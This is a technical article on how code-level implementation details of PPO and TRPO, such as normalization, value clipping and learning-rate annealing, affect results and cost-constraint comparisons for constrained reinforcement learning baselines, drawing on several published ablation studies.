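# How implementation details of PPO and TRPO affect safe reinforcement learning baselines

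## Constrained reinforcement learning and its standard baselines

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that earned more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which marks harmful or unwanted events. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost under a preset limit.

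Researchers usually compare a new algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning with a few older ones, called baselines. Most of these are based on two algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning, TRPO (2015) and PPO (2017), and inherit whatever makes those two work. This includes implementation details that don't appear in the equations, such as how the code rescales observations, how it initializes the weights of its neural networks, and whether it lowers the learning rate during training. On ordinary tasks, these details can affect results as much as the choice between PPO and TRPO. Much less is known about their effect under a cost limit, because few people have tested it directly.

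### A robot, a goal and some hazards

In a simple constrained reinforcement learning task, a small robot on a flat floor earns reward for getting closer to a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each time step it touches a hazard. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks of this kind, includes a similar robot with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards.

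The robot's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. For continuous actions, the policy is typically a bell curve whose mean is the output of a neural network and whose spread is set by separate parameters. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under the policy. The advantage A(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, minus V(s). If the robot is heading straight for the goal, continuing has a positive advantage and turning round has a negative one. Costs have their own return, value function and advantage. A positive cost advantage is undesirable because it means that the action is more costly than the policy's average action in that state.

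Training code has to estimate advantages from samples. It fits a second network, the critic, to predict V, and then computes for each step the error $e_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. The common estimator, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), adds up these errors along the trajectory:

$$\hat A_t = e_t + (\gamma\kappa)\,e_{t+1} + (\gamma\kappa)^2 e_{t+2} + \dots$$

The factor κ lies between 0 and 1. Most papers call it λ, but that symbol also denotes the Lagrange multiplier. Raising κ from 0 toward 1 makes the estimate depend less on the critic, which may be wrong, and more on the observed rewards, which are noisy.

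PPO, TRPO and their constrained versions are all on-policy. They gather new data with the current policy for each update and discard it afterwards. The advantages are estimated for the policy that collected the data, so they become inaccurate once the policy has changed much.

### The constrained problem

Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy, $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected cost, and d for the cost limit. The constrained problem is

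$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d .$$

With d = 20, the robot may spend an average of 20 time steps per episode in hazards, and should reach the goal as fast as it can within that limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines $J_C$ as a discounted sum, while *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) also allows a plain sum over an episode of fixed length. At the discount of 0.995 used in the first paper, a hazard contact 500 steps into an episode counts for about 0.08 of a contact at the start, whereas a plain sum counts the two equally.

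Running an ordinary algorithm with a fixed penalty for each contact requires choosing the penalty beforehand, and nobody knows the right value. Achiam and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for running in a circle, part of which lies outside the permitted zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1 the robot ran up very high constraint costs, and with 5 it never learned to earn any reward. A constraint lets the designer set the limit d and leaves the algorithm to find the penalty.

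### TRPO and PPO

PPO and TRPO both use the probability ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta(a|s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)$, where θ denotes the weights of the new policy. Multiplying each advantage by its ratio and averaging gives an estimate of how much better the new policy would do. This estimate is reliable only when the new policy is close to the old one, so each algorithm needs a way to limit how much the policy changes.

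Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, impose an explicit bound:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\rho\,\hat A\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]\le\delta .$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The theory behind TRPO concerns the largest divergence at any state, but the algorithm limits the average divergence, which is tractable. The original experiments set this limit, δ, to 0.01. TRPO replaces the objective with a linear approximation with gradient g, and the divergence with a quadratic approximation with matrix F. The conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver that never needs F written out in full, then finds the natural gradient, a direction x that satisfies Fx ≈ g. The quadratic approximation permits a step of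 at most $\sqrt{2\delta/x^{\mathsf T}Fx}$ times x. A line search shrinks this step until the true objective improves and the true average divergence is within δ. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" reports that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took a step so large that it ruined the policy.

PPO drops the matrix and the solver. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximize instead

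$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)\Big],$$

with ε = 0.2 as a typical value. Suppose an action has advantage +2 and the update has already raised its ratio to 1.3. The two terms are 2.6 and 2.4, the minimum is 2.4, and raising the ratio further gains nothing, so this sample stops pushing. If the ratio has instead fallen to 0.7, the minimum is the unclipped 1.4 and the sample keeps pulling the policy back. The program climbs this objective with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimizer, making several passes over the batch in small random portions (minibatches).

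The original comparison used seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. Using neither clipping nor a penalty scored −0.39, which was negative only because of one task, half cheetah.

Clipping in PPO removes the incentive to move the policy further from the old one, but does not prevent it from moving further. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that every ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, so the first gradient step is the same as it would be without clipping. How far the policy moves after that depends on the optimizer and its settings. TRPO measures the divergence before accepting a step, but basic PPO has no such check. One would therefore expect optimizer details to matter more in PPO.

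### Adding the cost: Lagrangian versions and CPO

The Lagrangian approach turns the constraint into a penalty whose size adapts during training. It looks for

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),$$

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost in units of reward. For a given λ the policy update is ordinary PPO or TRPO with reward minus λ times cost in place of reward. The multiplier then moves by

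$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

with η as its learning rate. If the robot averages 45 hazard steps against a limit of 20, and η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.25; once the cost drops below 20, λ falls again. PPO trained this way is PPO-Lagrangian, and TRPO trained this way is TRPO-Lagrangian.

The Lagrange multiplier λ always lags behind the agent's behaviour. Achiam and colleagues ran a Lagrangian baseline with TRPO-style steps and saw the cost jump in the circle task around iteration 350, when the four-legged robot learned to run and the multiplier could not rise fast enough. They tried multiplier learning rates of η = 0.001 and η = 0.01 and reported only the results for 0.01, which did better. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the open-source safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, warns that a large starting λ or a large η may leave the agent with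 little reward, while small ones may let it break the constraint.

CPO, introduced by Achiam and colleagues, adds a linear approximation of the cost constraint to TRPO's problem. The current policy's cost plus the predicted change must not exceed d. CPO computes how strongly to weigh cost in each update from the current batch alone, without carrying a multiplier over from the previous update. If no step inside the KL bound can satisfy the limit, CPO ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost. A line search follows in either case. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO held the limit better than their Lagrangian baseline, but Ray and colleagues later found the opposite ranking on Safety Gym. The two papers share an author, so unfamiliarity with CPO is unlikely to explain the difference.

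### One training iteration, with the details marked

The published equations leave many decisions to the programmer. Engstrom and colleagues catalogued nine of them in OpenAI Baselines, a widely used code collection, and the settings listed for OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian show what a cost signal adds. The first decision, made before any data exist, is how to draw the initial weights. OpenAI Baselines uses orthogonal matrices with a different scale for each layer instead of the default scheme. After that, one iteration for the robot runs roughly as follows.

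1. **Collecting data.** The robot drives for some thousands of steps. The code may shift and scale each observation to mean zero and variance one, then cut it off at ±10. It may divide rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum and clip those too. OmniSafe has separate switches for normalizing observations, rewards and costs, so a user can rescale one signal and leave another raw.

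2. **Estimating advantages.** Two critics, one for reward and one for cost, feed two sets of advantages. Each set can have its own discount and its own κ, and the program may or may not standardize it.

3. **Updating the multiplier.** The code compares the recent episode costs with d. OmniSafe's explanation places this after the policy update, but the outline of function calls on the same page lists it before. In the first order the policy responds to a violation one iteration later than in the second.

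4. **Updating the policy.** PPO-Lagrangian makes its passes with Adam. The learning rate may shrink over training, a cap may limit the length of the gradient, and OmniSafe offers an early stop if the KL divergence grows too large. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO take their single step, and here the details concern the solver: how many iterations it runs, and what share of the batch it uses to estimate F.

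5. **Updating the critics.** Schulman and colleagues' PPO paper fits the value network by plain squared error. OpenAI Baselines uses value clipping instead: it limits how far a prediction may move from its previous value and takes the larger of the clipped and unclipped errors. With a cost critic in the program, the choice comes up twice.

Achiam and colleagues report that κ = 1 for the cost advantages gave large overestimates of the cost gradient in their higher-dimensional tasks, which led the algorithm to take unsafe steps. They chose 0.5 after a search, though 0.92 worked nearly as well, and used 0.95 throughout for the reward advantages. They report this in an appendix, so anyone who reimplements the method from the main text alone could easily miss it.

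### Details, hyperparameters and bugs

A code-level detail is an implementation choice that changes how training works but is missing from, or barely mentioned in, the published description of the algorithm. The idea comes from Engstrom and colleagues, who call such choices "code-level optimizations". They exclude choices such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, because changing the software library is not meant to alter the training procedure.

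An implementation detail differs from a listed hyperparameter, such as ε, δ or γ, which a reader can copy because the paper names it and gives its value. It also differs from a bug, which makes the program do something its programmer did not intend.

None of these boundaries is sharp. An implementation detail can become a hyperparameter once someone documents it. Engstrom and colleagues list reward clipping and gradient clipping in their own hyperparameter tables, and OmniSafe has made weight initialization and learning-rate decay named settings. Engstrom and colleagues also count the tanh activation function as an implementation detail, although the PPO paper mentions it when describing its experiments. They thank a colleague for finding a bug in their first implementation of PPO and TRPO. If she had not found it, the bug would have affected their results just as an undocumented choice does,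 and readers could not have told the two apart from the paper.

### Return and cost together

On an ordinary task, the return is enough to judge the effect of an implementation detail, but a constrained task also requires measuring cost. Ray and colleagues recommend three measures: the return of the final policy, whether that policy satisfies the constraint, and the average cost over the whole of training, which they call the cost rate. Low cost alone is not enough, because a robot that stays at its starting point touches no hazards but achieves nothing. If the cost limit d is 20, a robot with a return of 18 and a cost of 19 is better than one with a return of 24 and a cost of 35, because the latter violates the constraint. Reducing cost further below the limit is not an improvement in itself, and a cost of 5 may only mean that the robot gave up reward it could have collected within the limit.

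A change can therefore improve one measure and worsen the other. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 in their simplest environments, the Lagrangian baseline satisfied the constraint, but its return could fall substantially. They disclosed that setting, but one hidden in the code can have the same effect. If the code divides every reward by ten and leaves the costs unchanged, the agent maximizes R/10 − λC, which is one tenth of R − 10λC, so each hazard contact weighs ten times as much as the printed λ suggests. The robot becomes more cautious and probably slower. With enough iterations, the multiplier may fall and cancel the change, but in a short run or with a small η, the lower cost would look like an advantage of the algorithm.

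When comparing papers, it also matters which cost each one plots. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues report a shaped cost because their algorithm constrained that quantity. The shaped cost is the real cost plus a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. A curve that settles at the limit in those plots is therefore not directly comparable with another paper's curve of actual hazard contacts, even if the limits are equal.

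## PPO and TRPO with their code details exchanged

If implementation details can matter as much as the choice of algorithm, two programs for the same algorithm should sometimes produce quite different agents. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, checked this with three implementations of TRPO: the original code, the version in a research library called rllab, and the version in OpenAI Baselines. Each program trained the same network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, for 2 million steps on each of five random seeds. Both tasks run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner, and Hopper is a single leg that has to hop forward without falling. The final returns, with standard errors, were:

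| TRPO implementation | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1939 ± 140 | 2674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2828 ± 70 |

The Baselines program came last on HalfCheetah and first on Hopper, so declaring one code base correct would not settle the matter. Five seeds is admittedly a small sample. When Henderson and colleagues split ten HalfCheetah runs of one TRPO configuration into two groups of five, the groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although only the seeds had changed. But the 1,734-point gap between the original code and Baselines on HalfCheetah is about six standard errors, which is hard to attribute to seeds. Henderson and colleagues blamed implementation differences that publications often omit, such as the programs' different optimizers for the value function, but they did not measure how much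 each difference contributed.

Engstrom and colleagues released code, *implementation matters*, that contains both PPO and TRPO and has manual switches for their implementation details. A researcher can therefore change either the algorithm or the details while keeping the other fixed.

### Nine details in OpenAI Baselines' PPO

The TRPO code in Baselines lacks the nine details that Engstrom and colleagues listed in its PPO code. Some of the numbers below come from *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a line-by-line reading of the PPO code.

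1. **Value clipping**, with the loss given below.
2. **Reward scaling**, with the procedure given below.
3. **Orthogonal initialization**, with a scale of √2 for hidden layers, 1 for the value output and 0.01 for the policy output. With so small a final scale, the untrained policy has a mean action near zero in every state.
4. **Learning-rate annealing**, on robotics tasks in a straight line from 0.0003 to 0.
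5. **Reward clipping**, at ±5 or ±10.
6. **Observation normalization**, to mean zero and variance one.
7. **Observation clipping**, usually at ±10.
8. **Tanh activations**, between the layers of both networks.
9. **Gradient clipping**, at a length of 0.5 for the combined gradient of the policy and value networks.

The value-clipping loss is

$$L^V=\max\Big[\big(V_{\text{new}}-V_{\text{targ}}\big)^2,\ \big(\text{clip}(V_{\text{new}},\,V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon,\,V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon)-V_{\text{targ}}\big)^2\Big],$$

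where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the network's prediction before the update and $V_{\text{targ}}$ is the value it should learn. Suppose the old prediction is 10, the target is 12 and ε is 0.2. Once the new prediction reaches 11, the plain error is 1² = 1, but the clipped prediction is 10.2 and its error is 1.8² = 3.24. The loss takes the larger number, which no longer depends on the network's weights, so this sample stops pushing. If the prediction had moved the wrong way, to 9, the plain error of 9 would be the larger one and the sample would pull it back. This is the same logic as in PPO's policy clipping.

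Reward scaling keeps a running sum of past rewards and divides by the standard deviation of that sum:

$$R_0=0,\qquad R_t=\gamma R_{t-1}+r_t,\qquad \tilde r_t=\frac{r_t}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_t)} .$$

The code does not subtract the mean, so a positive reward stays positive. But the divisor depends on everything the agent has earned so far, so the same raw reward can produce different training rewards. If an agent earns 1 at every step of a long episode, with γ = 0.99, the sum R climbs towards 100. The divisor, which is the standard deviation of R, grows from about 1.4 after five steps to about 24 after 500, so a reward of 1 becomes roughly 0.7 at step 5 and 0.04 at step 500. In a program with a cost signal, scaling the reward this way and leaving the cost raw would change the effective multiplier during training, even if the printed λ stayed constant. This follows from the formula, but the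 experiments in this section did not test it.

The two formulas also interact. In Baselines, the same ε, typically 0.2, sets the clipping width for both values and probability ratios. Ratios have no unit, but values are measured in units of reward. An agent that earns 3 per step at γ = 0.99 has values near 300. Under value clipping, a sample stops contributing to the gradient once its prediction has moved 0.2 toward its target in one iteration. A million steps in batches of 2,048 give only 488 iterations, which allow a total movement of about 98 at that rate. Predictions can move further because all samples share the network's weights, so updates from one sample also change the predictions for others. Still, value clipping is much more restrictive with raw rewards than with scaled ones. The documentation for RLlib, the Ray project's reinforcement learning library, describes the value-clipping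 parameter as sensitive to the scale of the rewards and recommends raising it if values are large.

### Switching four details on and off

Nine switches give 512 combinations, which were too many for Engstrom and colleagues to test. They tested all 16 combinations of the first four switches: value clipping, reward scaling, initialization and learning-rate annealing. For each combination, they trained PPO agents on two MuJoCo tasks, Humanoid and Walker2d (simulated bodies that have to walk forward), with a grid of learning rates and five seeds per rate. They then kept the learning rate with the best average reward for each combination, which left 80 agents per task. Choosing the rate separately for each combination is important because a detail such as annealing may require a different starting rate.

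For each detail, they plotted the final rewards of the 40 agents with it next to those of the 40 without it. Reward scaling, annealing and initialization each clearly shifted the reward distribution, and the highest rewards in the grid required all three. Value clipping was not among the details they found necessary. According to ICLR Blog Track, the result gives no evidence that value clipping helps, and a later study found it harmful.

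The plots average the effect of each detail over the settings of the other three, so they don't show whether, say, annealing helps only with scaled rewards. The five runs used to select each learning rate also appear to be the ones plotted, which favours combinations that did well by chance. The remaining five details, including observation normalization, were not tested individually here.

### Four algorithms on three tasks

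The ablation covers only PPO. To compare the effect of the details with the effect of the choice of algorithm, Engstrom and colleagues needed each algorithm with and without the details. PPO-M ("minimal") is PPO with plain squared error for the value network, raw rewards, default initialization, a fixed learning rate and none of the other listed details. TRPO+ is TRPO with details adapted from PPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each entry, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the results).

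| Algorithm | Policy step | Details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | PPO | yes | 3292 [3157, 3426] | 2513 [2391, 2632] | 806 [785, 827] |
| PPO-M | PPO | no | 2735 [2602, 2866] | 2142 [2008, 2279] | 674 [656, 695] |
| TRPO | TRPO | no | 2791 [2709, 2873] | 2043 [1948, 2136] | 586 [576, 596] |
| TRPO+ | TRPO | yes | 3050 [2976, 3126] | 2466 [2381, 2549] | 1030 [979, 1083] |

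They summarize each column with two numbers. Average algorithmic improvement (AAI) is the larger effect of changing the algorithm while the details stay on or stay off. Average code-level improvement (ACLI) is the larger effect of adding the details while the algorithm stays the same:

$$\text{AAI}=\max\{|\text{PPO}-\text{TRPO+}|,\ |\text{PPO-M}-\text{TRPO}|\}$$

$$\text{ACLI}=\max\{|\text{PPO}-\text{PPO-M}|,\ |\text{TRPO+}-\text{TRPO}|\}$$

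On Walker2d, changing the algorithm makes a difference of |3292 − 3050| = 242 with the details and |2735 − 2791| = 56 without them, so AAI is 242. Adding the details makes a difference of |3292 − 2735| = 557 for PPO and |3050 − 2791| = 259 for TRPO, so ACLI is 557. The published values are 99 and 421 for Hopper, and 224 and 444 for Humanoid. (The means in the table give 423 for Hopper, a small discrepancy that changes nothing.)

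Despite their names, both measures take the maximum of two differences, which can exaggerate an effect. Averaging the differences instead gives 149 for the algorithm and 408 for the details on Walker2d, 73 and 397 on Hopper, and 156 and 288 on Humanoid. The details still have the larger effect on all three tasks, though on Humanoid by less than a factor of two.

### Where the algorithm still matters

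Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the details are responsible for most of PPO's gain over TRPO. In the table, PPO beats plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Switching from TRPO to PPO-M, which changes only the algorithm, loses 56 points on Walker2d but gains 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. The details therefore account for the whole gain on Walker2d, about four fifths of it on Hopper and three fifths on Humanoid.

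They also go too far in writing that, with the details fixed as on or off, the choice of algorithm does not seem to affect reward significantly on any task. In three of the six such comparisons in the table, the confidence intervals don't overlap: Walker2d with the details, and Humanoid both with and without them. On Humanoid, changing PPO to TRPO+ gains more reward (224 points) than adding the details to PPO-M (132 points).

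Humanoid also shows that the choice of algorithm and the code details interact. PPO leads TRPO by 88 points without the details and trails it by 224 with them. AAI does not show this reversal because it discards the signs of the differences. The details raise TRPO's return by 76% on Humanoid and PPO's by only 20%, while on Walker2d PPO benefits more (20% against 9%). Subtracting a fixed amount from a published score therefore cannot correct for the details.

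However, part of TRPO+'s lead on Humanoid may come from a more thorough hyperparameter search. For PPO, Engstrom and colleagues took the configuration of code details from OpenAI Baselines and searched over the value network's learning rate, the clipping constant and the learning-rate schedule. For TRPO+, they searched over the code details as well. They also gave TRPO+ a schedule that changes the KL limit δ during training, which PPO does not have. They meant this as the counterpart of learning-rate annealing, since TRPO's policy step has no Adam learning rate to lower. The adaptation is reasonable, but it means that TRPO+ differs from TRPO by more than PPO's code details.

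The final settings differ in other ways too. On Humanoid, TRPO+ used κ = 0.85 in its advantage estimates, while PPO, PPO-M and TRPO used 0.95. Papers routinely report κ as a hyperparameter, so some of the 444 points that ACLI attributes to details may be due to κ instead. This problem doesn't affect Walker2d and Hopper, where all four algorithms used 0.95. The tables also list PPO's gradient-norm limit as −1, while TRPO+ used limits of 1 and 0.5. A norm can't be negative, so −1 presumably means that gradient clipping, the ninth detail on the paper's own list, was off for PPO.

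These results do not support the older view that PPO's clipping explains its advantage over TRPO. In all six comparisons between an algorithm with the details and the same algorithm without them, the confidence intervals do not overlap. But a fairer conclusion is that the details usually matter more than the algorithm and can also decide which algorithm performs better. This is a concern for constrained baselines, because a comparison of PPO-Lagrangian with CPO is also a comparison of a PPO step with a TRPO step. The results leave open whether the details could reverse that comparison too, because they all concern reward. An equivalent experiment on constrained algorithms would also have to record cost.

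### How far one update moves the policy

Engstrom and colleagues also examined whether the details change how well PPO and TRPO keep each update close to the old policy, which the final reward doesn't measure.

The gradient of PPO's objective shows why clipping alone can't guarantee this. For a single sample with advantage $\hat A$ and probability ratio ρ, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L=\begin{cases}\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le1+\varepsilon\ \text{ or }\ \rho\hat A<\text{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

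(Engstrom and colleagues print the last inequality reversed, which would contradict the minimum in PPO's objective.) At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so every sample falls in the first case. The first step is therefore unclipped, and its length does not depend on ε. If that step takes a ratio from 1 to 1.5 for an action with positive advantage, the sample's gradient drops to zero. The sample then stops pushing the ratio up, but it does not bring the ratio back to the clipping limit of 1.2.

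With the Baselines settings for robotics tasks, the first gradient step is one of 320 in each update. Each iteration collects 2,048 timesteps, splits them into 32 minibatches of 64 and makes ten passes over them. Any later gradient step can overshoot in the same way, because a step on one minibatch can change the ratios of samples outside it.

Engstrom and colleagues trained TRPO, PPO and PPO-M on Humanoid and compared successive policies every 25 steps, recording the largest probability ratio in the batch and the mean KL divergence. TRPO kept the KL divergence near its bound of 0.07, as its line search is meant to ensure. PPO and PPO-M also kept it low, although neither had an explicit KL bound. However, the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded 1 + ε in both PPO variants. Measurements on data not used in the update were similar.

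These two results are compatible. One extreme value among thousands of samples is enough to push the maximum past the limit, while the mean KL divergence reflects the typical state. For ordinary reward, the mean probably matters most. A constrained agent may be more exposed to the extremes if its costs come from a few rare states, but this is conjecture, since Engstrom and colleagues had no cost signal. They also measured well-tuned agents, so PPO with a poorly chosen learning rate might not keep the KL divergence as low.

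The details also changed how the KL divergence developed over training. It drifted upwards in PPO-M, but in full PPO it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Both programs use the same clipped objective, so the difference must come from the rest of the code or its settings. Learning-rate annealing is an obvious candidate for the later fall, since smaller steps move the policy less, but the experiment changed all the details together, so its effect can't be separated from theirs.

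### PPO without clipping

If the optimizer contributes so much to PPO's performance, PPO might work without clipping. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by setting the clipping limit ε to 10³², which is too large to have any effect, and searching for a good configuration of the code details. They call this version PPO-NoClip.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3292 [3157, 3426] | 2513 [2391, 2632] | 806 [785, 827] |
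| PPO-NoClip | 2867 [2701, 3024] | 2371 [2316, 2424] | 831 [798, 869] |
| PPO-M | 2735 [2602, 2866] | 2142 [2008, 2279] | 674 [656, 695] |

PPO-NoClip, which has the code details but no clipping, did at least as well as PPO-M, which has clipping but not the details. Its mean is higher on every task, although the intervals overlap on Walker2d. Engstrom and colleagues add that PPO-NoClip often matches full PPO. It does on Humanoid, and the intervals just overlap on Hopper, but it falls 425 points short on Walker2d.

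PPO-NoClip may avoid ruinous updates by using small learning rates. In the hyperparameter tables, its learning rates for the policy are between five and seven and a half times lower than those of PPO. On Walker2d, it used 0.0000725, against 0.0004 for PPO. A small enough learning rate keeps the policy close to the old one without clipping, and clipping probably makes a larger one safe. The experiment does not show that one can remove clipping from an existing program without changing anything else. In Schulman and colleagues' original comparison, the version with neither clipping nor a penalty got by far the worst score because of half cheetah, a task that Engstrom and colleagues did not include.

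### Details outside the nine

The list of nine is not complete. An ICLR Blog Track post lists 13 core details in the Baselines code and 9 more for continuous actions, though some of these are part of the published method. One of the listed details is a small constant in Adam that prevents division by zero. Baselines sets it to 10⁻⁵, while Engstrom and colleagues kept their software library's default of 10⁻⁸. Their PPO still scored close to the published Baselines results, with 3292 against 3424 on Walker2d and 2513 against 2316 on Hopper.

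Baselines also treats an episode that stops because of a time limit as if the task had ended, and counts everything afterwards as worth zero. If a constrained program copies this for its cost critic, the critic will underestimate the future cost of states shortly before the time limit. Observations usually don't include the time, so the error can spread to similar states earlier in the episode.

Even a citation of OpenAI Baselines is ambiguous without a version number, because the repository went through several revisions. An ICLR Blog Track post lists scores of about 275, 114 and 409 for three of them on the Atari game Breakout. Different people produced these scores, so the revisions may not explain all of the variation.

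Engstrom and colleagues' most important omission for constrained algorithms is advantage normalization. The Baselines code subtracts the mean from the advantages and divides by their standard deviation, separately in every minibatch of 64 samples. Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues reviewed popular repositories of reinforcement learning code and put this operation among the most popular and influential details they found. It is in neither Engstrom and colleagues' list of nine details nor their hyperparameter tables, so a reader can't tell whether PPO-M and TRPO normalized their advantages, or whether the comparison would show the same effects without normalization.

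## A 250,000-agent test of individual design choices

Engstrom and colleagues tested only four of their nine details separately. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) turned more than 50 implementation decisions into options of a single program and trained over 250,000 agents with it. (The 2021 conference version, *What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?*, reports the same experiments.) With every option set as in OpenAI Baselines, the agents scored about as well as those in the original PPO paper. The tasks were Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Ant, a four-legged walker.

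### Varying choices in groups

Changing one choice while keeping the rest fixed can mislead when the best value of one choice depends on another. For example, setting momentum to 0.9 in RMSprop, an alternative to Adam, makes each step about ten times as long, because the optimizer adds up past gradients with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which sum to 10. A researcher who turns on momentum without lowering the learning rate is therefore mostly measuring the effect of longer steps.

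Randomizing every choice at once doesn't work either. Some values prevent learning, and if each of 50 choices had a 20% chance of getting such a value, only about one configuration in 70,000 would avoid them all. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore sorted the choices into eight groups, such as network architecture, normalization and optimizers, and varied one group at a time. For each group and task, they drew 2,000 or 4,000 random configurations and kept all other choices at a base configuration close to Baselines' PPO. They included the Adam learning rate in every group because it interacts with many other choices.

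Each configuration had three training runs with different seeds, lasting 2 million steps on Ant and Humanoid and 1 million on the other tasks. Every 100,000 steps, the agent ran 100 test episodes. A run's score is its average return over all these tests, so both fast learning and a good final policy raise it. A configuration's score is the median of its three runs' scores.

The study evaluated each value, such as "observation normalization on", by the 95th percentile of the scores of all configurations with that value. This is roughly the best score to expect from 20 random settings of the other choices in the group, so a value can score well even if it works only with some tuning.

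The design still depends on the base configuration, which is unusual in collecting only eight consecutive steps from each of 256 parallel copies of the task, for 2,048 steps per iteration. An advantage estimate therefore contains at most eight observed rewards and relies on the critic for everything after them. This seems to have hurt performance on Walker2d. The 95th percentile score across its configurations was 565 in the group that varied the policy loss, but 1,431 in the group that varied data collection and 1,564 in the group that varied normalization. Some of the Walker2d results outside the latter two groups therefore come from weak agents.

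### Observation and value normalization

Observation normalization was crucial on every task except Hopper. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not test why it helps, but a partial explanation is that Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.0003, one step on a weight changes a hidden unit's input by 0.0003 if the observed quantity is 1, and by 0.03 if it is 100. Without normalization, quantities with large values dominate learning and can push tanh units into the range where their output barely changes. Clipping the normalized observations made little difference.

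*NASDAQ* (2026) reports a similar exception for Hopper in an ablation of an off-policy algorithm, which also learns from old data. Simple observation normalization raised the return on Humanoid from 4,977 to 9,658. On Hopper, the return fell from 1,959 to 1,697, though the confidence intervals overlap. However, the returns on HalfCheetah and Walker2d rose by only about 1% each, so the benefit on those tasks may depend on the algorithm.

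Value normalization applies the same idea to the critic's targets. The network predicts a standardized value, and the program converts the prediction back into reward units. Value normalization was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid and helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, but it clearly hurt performance on Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect that the normalization changes how fast the critic learns.

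A rough calculation supports them. The critic's last layer combines 64 tanh outputs, none larger than 1, and a constant. If Adam moves each weight by 0.0003 per gradient step, these weights can change the prediction by at most about 0.02 per step, or 6 per iteration of 320 gradient steps. For an agent whose values are near 300, the last layer alone would need about 50 iterations to reach that scale, which is 100,000 environment steps of a million-step run. Changes in earlier layers can shorten this somewhat. With normalized targets, the network only has to produce numbers around 1. This explains why normalization can help, but there is no established explanation for why it hurts on Walker2d.

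Value clipping, which slows the critic down, hurt performance at all four thresholds they tried, from 0.001 to 1.

The two choices may interact, and the paper is inconsistent about whether value clipping was on in the normalization experiment. Andrychowicz and colleagues say in a footnote that they turned it off. But the appendix describes the experiment as using the default for every choice outside the group, and the default for value clipping is 0.2. Someone who rebuilt the experiment from the appendix alone would therefore train the critic with value clipping on.

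### Advantage normalization and the scale of the loss

Normalizing advantages separately in each minibatch had little effect. This may seem odd for an operation that Rao and colleagues put among the most influential details in popular code, but much of it follows from how Adam works. Adam changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon_{\text{Adam}}},$$

where α is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient and $\hat v$ is a running average of its square. Multiplying the policy loss by a constant c multiplies $\hat m$ by c and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by c as well. The factor cancels as long as $\epsilon_{\text{Adam}}$ is small compared with $\sqrt{\hat v}$. This condition probably held in the sweep, because Andrychowicz and colleagues found no difference between values of $\epsilon_{\text{Adam}}$ from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴. It also suggests that the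 gap between Baselines' 10⁻⁵ and the 10⁻⁸ that Engstrom and colleagues used was harmless.

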